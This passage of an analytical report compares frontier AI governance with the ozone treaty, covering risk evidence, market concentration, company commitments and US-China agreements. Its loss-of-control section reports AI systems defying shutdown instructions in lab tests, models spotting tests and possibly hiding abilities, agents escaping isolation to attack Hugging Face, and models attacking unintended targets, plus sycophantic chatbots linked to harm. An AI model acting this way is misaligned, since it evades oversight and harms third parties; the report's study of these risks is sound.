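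This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Only nine people finished, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the novices' success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the much stronger models of 2026.

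A trial with novices also doesn't show what AI could do for trained scientists. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

There is less doubt about how bad the worst case would be. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, and an engineered one might kill as many. Nobody can yet say how much AI adds to that danger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts studies showing that AI is gradually reducing the expertise required, but says it cannot draw confident conclusions about the extent of the risk.

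### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their instructions and they cannot readily stop it. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. These tests show that the behavior is possible, but because they are artificial, they provide little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Good test results are also weaker evidence of safety than they were a few years ago, though bad results are still evidence of danger. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual or hide a dangerous ability.

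The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing the cyber abilities of its AI agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its own brief investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

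METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. This fits what Grey and Segerie call specification gaming, in which a system pursues the goal it was given in ways its developers didn't want. This behavior isn't evidence that the agents had a lasting plan against people. But the company's isolation measures failed, hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody had authorized, and their developer didn't trace the attack to them until a week after it ended. Loss of control has therefore been observed, at least for a short time and with limited damage.

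A British government test suggests that such behavior may become more common as models improve. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model tasks in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

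Estimates of the possible harm range from a nuisance to human extinction. The larger estimates depend on systems resisting correction for a long time, which the July agents did not do. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to do that. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not do catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is a reason for caution, but we cannot infer from it how likely the harm is.

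### Accidents

Accidents are the best-documented harm to people, and many can happen without a frontier model. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and the panel links this tendency to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Families have sued the companies, so courts may still have to decide how far the chatbots were to blame. In Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

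Each of these accidents harms one person or a few. A larger one could occur if many hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the same model and it failed everywhere at once. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, lists such a failure among possible AI crises. The amount of harm would depend more on how many organizations used the model than on how capable it was.

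Some incidents belong to more than one category. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests that had been running since April, according to Anadolu Agency. People had accidentally set up the tests wrongly, but the models then attacked targets nobody had intended.

### Where the uncertainty lies

| Danger | Is harm shown? | How large could it be? | Where does it begin? |
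|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, though AI's contribution is unmeasured | Possibly a country's infrastructure | Probably no single point |
| Biological weapons | No | Many millions of deaths | Unknown |
| Loss of control | Yes, briefly and on a small scale | Disputed, up to extinction | Unknown |
| Accidents | Yes | Usually small, larger if many depend on one model | Below the frontier |

The harms observed so far are mostly small or recoverable. For the two that might kill millions, biological weapons and loss of control, the danger point is unknown. That kind of uncertainty destroyed cooperation in the threshold experiments, even though the players knew the range in which the danger point lay. Nobody has established such a range for either of these two harms.

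### What the experts dispute

Much of the public disagreement is about how capable AI will become. In a September 2026 paper, more than 20 researchers tentatively extrapolated that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. If AI systems then did most of the work of improving their successors, people might have little time to notice and correct a dangerous tendency.

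Other forecasters expect much slower change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among experts, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

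Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). In September, the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence. If they are right, the most extreme scenarios of losing control of AI are further away or will require different technology.

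The danger could be near even if the sceptics are right that human-level AI is far off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to match a human professional in every occupation, and neither would a model that helped someone make a pathogen. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous, because some harms may require less than human-level ability and others more.

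In their survey, Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress until 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Their "evidence dilemma" for governments resembles Collingridge's dilemma of control, but they add that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work.

### Who produces the evidence

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which have standardized independent assessment. Manufacturers of CFCs also paid for research, but governments could measure ozone independently with balloons or satellites.

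Outsiders need a company's permission to examine the inside of a closed model. The UK AI Security Institute could test GPT-6 Astra before release and without safeguards only because OpenAI cooperated. Researchers can study open-weight models more freely because the developers publish the trained parameters. But anyone can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and the developers cannot see how people use the models.

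Governments may also never hear of some incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led study with foreign contributors, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Knowledge of incidents therefore depends heavily on what companies detect and decide to disclose.

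The UN panel is the first global scientific body on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favor. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States and China. Their task is to assess the evidence without recommending policies, and they may not consider military uses of AI.

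The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said it included only findings that had broad scientific consensus (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). This makes the report cautious, but as a result a danger the scientists disagree about may get less attention than its possible size deserves.

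In their 2026 assessments, the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report and the World Internet Conference broadly agree that some current misuse is real and that the conditions for a catastrophe are poorly understood. The first two are not independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. The World Internet Conference's agreement is more informative because its contributors include Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, although its assessment states that it speaks for no country.

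None of these assessments has the standing of the 1986 ozone assessment, which NASA helped publish. The United States voted against the UN panel and, unlike China, is not listed among the countries that nominated advisers to the Safety Report. Scientists had forecast ozone loss, but no AI assessment yet estimates how much harm to expect from models of a given capability, so a government cannot calculate what it would gain from a limit.

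### What company thresholds measure

In 2025, 12 AI companies published or updated documents that set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These thresholds mostly mark when a company should take precautions, rather than the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show the difference. In February, as a precaution, it treated a model as having reached its "High" cyber level. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and on 1 September it decided that Astra had (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers with restrictions on its cyber abilities. Reaching "Critical" changed the safeguards and the list of customers, but the company evidently thought the model safe enough to release under those conditions.

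When a company must act unless it can rule out a danger, whether it must act also depends on how much testing it does. Suppose that a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its true success rate is then 14 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14). If it fails in all 200 attempts, the limit is 1.5 per cent. A company that restricts any model whose success rate might exceed 5 per cent, judged by this limit, would restrict the model after 20 attempts but release the same model after 200.

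A success rate in a test also doesn't measure harm in the world, which depends on who uses the model, what else they need and how well the victims defend themselves. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the UN panel points out that nobody outside the company verifies them, so two companies could classify equally dangerous models differently.

An arbitrary line can still be useful in an agreement. The 50 per cent cut in CFCs was arbitrary, but governments could all see whether a country had complied. A capability threshold could serve the same purpose if every developer used the same tests and outsiders could check the results, but neither condition is met at present.

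### The comparison with the ozone hole

Like the discovery of the ozone hole, the attack on Hugging Face was surprising and easy for the public to understand, and it came while governments were already discussing the danger. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules usually follow a crisis, citing the Chernobyl accident and the 2008 financial crisis. By their reasoning, the incidents of 2026 could make possible an agreement that governments had failed to reach through foresight.

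The ozone and AI cases differ in what remained uncertain. In 1985 scientists could measure the loss of ozone over Antarctica but did not know its cause. In 2026 OpenAI identified the cause of the break-in within days, and the dispute is over what it implies about more capable models. The Antarctic loss was also a severe local example of the damage that scientists feared elsewhere. The break-in, at one company, is a small example of lost control and provides almost no evidence about biological weapons.

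Independent scientists could also return to Antarctica each spring and measure the ozone hole again. The records of the July attack belong to the companies involved, and METR could investigate only what it was allowed to see. Nobody can repeat the attack to test rival explanations.

The remedies also differ. Once scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, the only way to close it was to stop emitting such gases. After the attack on Hugging Face, a government could reasonably require companies to isolate their tests better without restricting the models themselves. The incident therefore supports security rules more directly than a limit on capability.

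Companies and governments responded to the incidents. OpenAI paused some of its training, and the heads of several companies called for slower development. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and AP described it as a promise to "self-police".

It is too early to tell whether the incidents will move governments to act. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the ozone hole was reported, and the 1986 assessment came out in between. The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its first since the attack, is due before a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

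## How few are the producers of frontier AI, and what do they want?

Five American companies run the best-equipped frontier AI laboratories, about the same number of companies as dominated CFC production in the 1980s. The makers of open-weight models are only about four months behind. Several of the five have called for binding rules or slower development, but they have promised little that would slow them down if their rivals kept developing at the same pace.

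### Developers and their computing power

Developers need huge numbers of specialized chips to train AI models and run them for customers, so computing power is a reasonable measure of their size. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. It converts their various chips into equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

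| Developer | Computing power (thousands of H100s) | 90% range (thousands of H100s) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

The Herfindahl index for these shares is about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 firms of equal size. This is close to 2,000, the minimum for five firms, so none of them dominates the group. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others stayed at their central estimates, the index would rise only to about 2,450.

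These shares leave out everyone else who uses AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips working worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. The five developers would then have used 38 per cent of the total. If installation takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to 51 per cent. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

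OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share may grow quickly. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20 per cent and their computing power grew a third faster each year than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and the two companies could not keep up that pace unless the world built chips and data centres much faster.

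### Owners, chipmakers and states

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips. Epoch AI found that five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent.

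These companies have close financial ties. Google owns shares in Anthropic, rents chips to it, resells its models and competes with it through Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, another competitor, has agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. A limit on one developer's computing power would therefore also take business away from some of its rivals.

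Chip manufacturing is much more concentrated. Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips hire other companies, called foundries, to make them. In the second quarter of 2026, Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5 per cent of the foundry market, South Korea's Samsung 5.9 and China's SMIC 5.4, according to the Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, using a different count, puts TSMC's share at 75 per cent in the following quarter. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including those in phones and televisions, and TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is probably higher. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips.

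| What is measured | Largest shares | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by the five developers | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| AI chips worldwide, by owner | Google 25%; Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together 36%; Meta about 10% | At least 1,150 | At most 9 |
| AI chips worldwide, by the owner's home state | United States at least 71%, China 5% | At least 5,050 | At most 2 |
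| Foundry output | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% | 5,350 | 1.9 |

Two of the figures are minimums because the published shares are incomplete. The index for chip owners is based on an equal split of the combined 36 per cent held by Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and an unequal split would raise it. The index for home states is based on treating only the five large American owners as American. It would be about 9,000 if every owner outside China were American.

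The states that negotiators would need depend on what they want to limit. The United States could restrict most of the leading developers by domestic law, but a limit on advanced chips would also require cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan could be difficult to include in a treaty because most governments do not recognize it as a state.

A company's home country is also only a rough guide to where its chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres abroad, and a Chinese developer can rent computing power outside China. The host government could inspect such a data centre even if its owner and user were both foreign.

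### How the technology spreads

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. They are also cheap. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. The financial research firm Morningstar found that the price of processing text with AI fell 97 per cent from the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

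Chinese companies have kept up with little computing power of their own. Their 5 per cent share comes to about a million H100s, fewer than Anthropic alone was using. That figure excludes chips they rented abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI quotes one estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would add about a tenth to the Chinese total. The number of chips a developer owns is therefore a poor guide to how far behind it is, although it may matter more for how many customers it can serve.

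Customers still pay for the leading models. In August 2026 open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13 per cent in April. Yet Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Many customers apparently use cheap models for routine work and pay much more for the best model when a task is hard. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so even a lead of a few months is very valuable.

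### How long a limit on the leaders would cover the frontier

If today's leaders stopped improving their models and everyone else continued at the usual pace, outsiders would reach the frontier in about four months. The limit would last longer if it only slowed the leaders. Let G be the outsiders' lag in months of normal progress, f the outsiders' pace as a fraction of normal, and l the leaders' pace. Outsiders then catch up after

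T = G/(f − l)

months, provided that f is greater than l. With a lag of four months, the results are:

| Leaders' pace under the limit | Outsiders at the usual pace | Outsiders at half the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 8 months |
| A quarter of the usual pace | 5 months | 16 months |
| Half the usual pace | 8 months | Never |

Outsiders may well slow down if the leaders do. Some improve their models by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, and they would soon run out of better answers to copy. But the leaders' best researchers might leave for companies without a limit.

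The lag also looks longer when measured from the leaders' internal models. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. An open model that matched them four months after June would come eight months after Anthropic first had them. A rule on internal development would therefore have more time to work than the four-month figure suggests, but a rule that applied only to public releases would not.

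In these examples, a limit on the leading American companies would cover the frontier for 4 to 16 months, unless outsiders slowed down as much as the leaders. After that, developers outside the limit could make the others' restraint worthless, as with Schelling's whalers. The limit would still be useful if governments needed a few months to fix a specific danger, as software companies did when Anthropic held back Mythos. To last longer, it would also have to cover the developers of open-weight models, or the chips that everyone needs. Neither change would recall a model whose parameters people had already downloaded.

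### What the companies have asked for

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right."

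Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, an Indian news site, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

None of these replies committed a company to slowing down. An evaluator can observe a developer without restricting it, and Musk did not say what SpaceXAI would do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-offering document, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down alone. The public statements do not show whether Anthropic would slow down once its rivals did, as in a coordination game, or would then be tempted to race ahead, as in a prisoners' dilemma.

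Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an article in the newsletter itbb. The company replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. It also reclassified some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

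DuPont kept its conditional promise to stop making CFCs, though slowly, while Anthropic withdrew its own promise before it was tested. Anthropic's promise may still have been sincere when it was made. A company may expect its competitors to follow its example, find that they do not, and decide that pausing alone would only let them take the lead.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules would also bind its American rivals, but not developers in China unless Chinese models needed permission to operate in the United States.

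### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies must describe the risks to their business before they sell shares to the American public. Anthropic did so on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outsiders can therefore see Anthropic's interests more clearly than OpenAI's, because OpenAI plans to postpone its share offering until 2027.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing deal with risks. The company warns investors that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack sufficient safeguards and oversight. It also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could provoke "sweeping regulatory responses" that would harm its business.

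Investors should not read too much into either warning. A company that mentions a risk in advance is harder to sue if the risk comes true, so lawyers tend to list everything. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, as saying that long lists are common. Even so, the risks in SpaceX's filing took up only 38 pages.

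Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic acknowledged its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar limits. Mowshowitz summarizes the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and says it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A limit on automated AI research would affect the plan directly. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

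Anthropic also has less to fall back on than the CFC makers had. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI. That revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026)). Google and Meta could accept a limit on frontier models more easily because they could survive on advertising revenue. But a company's dependence on AI does not determine its position, since Meta doubts the need for a slowdown and Anthropic has asked for one.

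### Does frontier AI have a substitute?

A substitute for frontier AI, like the replacements for CFCs, would have to do the same work without the danger.

The nearest equivalent to a CFC substitute is a model with strong safeguards. Anthropic's filters block requests related to biological weapons, but they also block some legitimate biology. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei writes that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors advertise their own more permissive models. Anthropic is therefore in much the same position as a maker of CFC substitutes before the treaty, because some customers will not choose its safer product while the alternative is legal.

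An invented example shows which companies would want a rule. Suppose two companies each earn 50 from models without filters. Adding filters costs a company 5, and if only one company adds them, it also loses 10 in sales to the other.

| | B filters | B does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | 45, 45 | 35, 60 |
| A does not filter | 60, 35 | 50, 50 |

A company that would filter anyway gains 10 from a rule that makes its rival filter too (45 instead of 35), while the rival loses 15 (45 instead of 60). If neither had intended to filter, both would lose 5 from the rule and should oppose it. Support for mandatory safeguards should therefore come mainly from companies that have already adopted them. This fits Anthropic's case, although one company is weak evidence.

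Safeguards are an incomplete substitute. They make misuse harder, but do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control during a test, before any customer has used it. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In cybersecurity, the useful and dangerous abilities are nearly the same, since a model that finds flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker. Restricting access to trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, helps but also shrinks the market.

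If governments instead limited how capable models could be, developers would have no substitute to sell for the prohibited models. They could earn money from less capable or specialized models, but they and their cheaper competitors already sell those. In this respect, the leading AI companies are more like the producers of methyl bromide than like DuPont.

### Who would gain from a shared limit?

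A producer with no substitute to sell may still want a limit if the limit keeps competitors out. Whether this would happen with AI depends on what the rule restricts.

A cap on capability would hurt the leading developers. If nobody could build a model better than today's best, developers of open-weight models would reach the cap in about four months and then sell equally capable models for less. The leading developers would have nothing better to offer, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from new models.

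A slower pace for everyone would instead prolong the leader's advantage. If all developers moved at half speed, outsiders would need eight months instead of four to match a leader's newest model. The leader could charge a high price for twice as long and would not have to replace the model so soon. But if the rule slowed only the American leaders, they would lose their lead after eight months and then fall behind. The leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to support a slower pace if it also applies to the companies behind them. DuPont had a similar concern about its European rivals.

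A limit on the number of chips would divide the industry. Chips would become scarcer, so companies that own them could charge more rent. Tight supply had already raised the hourly rent for an AI chip by about 30 per cent in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google, which rents out chips, would probably gain, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent them, would pay more. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips and lose revenue unless higher prices made up the difference.

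### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulators towards its own interests. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist for the Los Angeles Times, accuses the largest AI companies of this, arguing that the government regulation they have proposed is "tantamount to self-regulation".

One reason for suspicion is that rules often cost large and small companies about the same amount. If testing and reporting cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. A rule can avoid this by exempting small developers, but the exemption has to end before they become dangerous.

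The critics' best evidence is a leaked federal bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with Congress. Mowshowitz judges it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that it would also make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model. In June 2026 Amodei had argued publicly that the government should have the power to block releases. The bill is a better guide to what Anthropic would accept, because a company can support such a power in an essay and still draft a law that makes it nearly useless.

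In his reply, Amodei took responsibility for some mistakes, including the handling of the bill, but argued that Anthropic had accepted large commercial costs for safety. It had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and had asked for a stronger version than the one that passed. He wrote that it had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June. It had also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.

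The restrictions on China are less convincing evidence than the delay of Mythos because they also weaken foreign competitors, as do the American controls on chip exports, which Anthropic supports. Amodei says that supporting the controls has caused trouble with business partners, presumably because some of them sell chips. By delaying Mythos, Anthropic gave up sales while its rivals remained free to sell their own models. It may also have feared blame for attacks that used the model, but that fear would still make a company more cautious.

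A rule that serves a company's interests can still be good. CFC producers, for example, stood to gain from a treaty that also protected the ozone layer. Legislators can judge a rule written by an AI company by asking whether it would reduce the danger if it applied only to that company. Mandatory filters on biological requests would pass this test, but overriding state law would not. Companies do have a fair complaint about having to follow fifty sets of rules.

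### Would the support survive binding rules?

Anthropic could probably afford a pause. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the company owed about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, or $45–64 billion a year. Its reserves would cover those payments for two to three years even if it had no revenue.

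Shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to oppose a limit. Its seven founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a single special share. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also by law balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. These arrangements leave the decision largely to the founders but do not oblige them to accept a limit.

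The contracts still give Anthropic a strong reason to keep growing. Most cannot be cancelled, and some require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. If training were limited, Anthropic could still use at least some of those chips to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and customers in 2025. If Anthropic's split is similar, a halt to research would mean finding customers for up to half of its capacity while its models aged.

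All five companies would find it hardest to accept a rule that bound them before it bound Chinese developers. Anthropic's dropped commitment and its filing both suggest that it would resist such a rule. Amodei supports export controls partly because he thinks they let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a position of strength, so he evidently wants a lead to bargain with. Chinese companies have the opposite interest, because a limit that froze computing power at current levels would leave them with about 5 per cent of the world's AI chips. Their government would have little reason to sign it without something in return.

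## What have governments agreed on frontier AI, and what would a binding treaty add?

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how capable an AI model may be or how much computing power a developer may use to train it. A European convention and an EU law create binding duties, but neither caps development. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, and reportedly to keep people involved in military decisions. A treaty could add a common limit and a way to check compliance, but computing power is harder to limit than CFCs were.

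### Two binding texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that the AI systems it covers are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its exemptions leave out much of frontier AI. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state may apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other measures. The United States signed in 2024 but is not bound unless it ratifies, and China took no part in the drafting.

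The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, is more specific. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip carries out (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic at its revenue rate in the first half of 2026.

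The Act applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU, so the EU can enforce its rule at its border without the exporter's agreement, as a country that imports seed can under the Cartagena Protocol. But the Act does not restrict which models a developer trains if it stays out of the European market, and it does not cover military systems. It does more to protect European customers than to protect Europeans from a model that escapes its developer's control in another country.

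### Declarations, a UN forum and an accord

At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic was one of the 16, and in February 2026 it removed a similar promise from its own safety policy. At a third summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

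The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, along with the scientific panel. Governments can discuss AI there, but the dialogue has no power to impose rules. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and it contains no commitments for any other state. It could still help a later treaty if the promised outside auditors produce evidence that governments do not have.

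### What the United States and China agreed

On 25 September 2026, as Xi Jinping ended a visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI", and it dates the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026".

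The incident channel resembles the convention on early notice of nuclear accidents that governments adopted after Chernobyl, but it imposes no legal duty to give notice. When the United States and China announced the channel, it had no start date, and they did not specify which incidents would justify its use or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

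Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that gained unauthorized access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo added that before the two governments could warn each other about serious incidents, they would need to make their own companies report them.

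The dialogue had already begun on a small scale. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first talks on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes agreements made at that meeting to continue talking, but no separate round of the AI dialogue.

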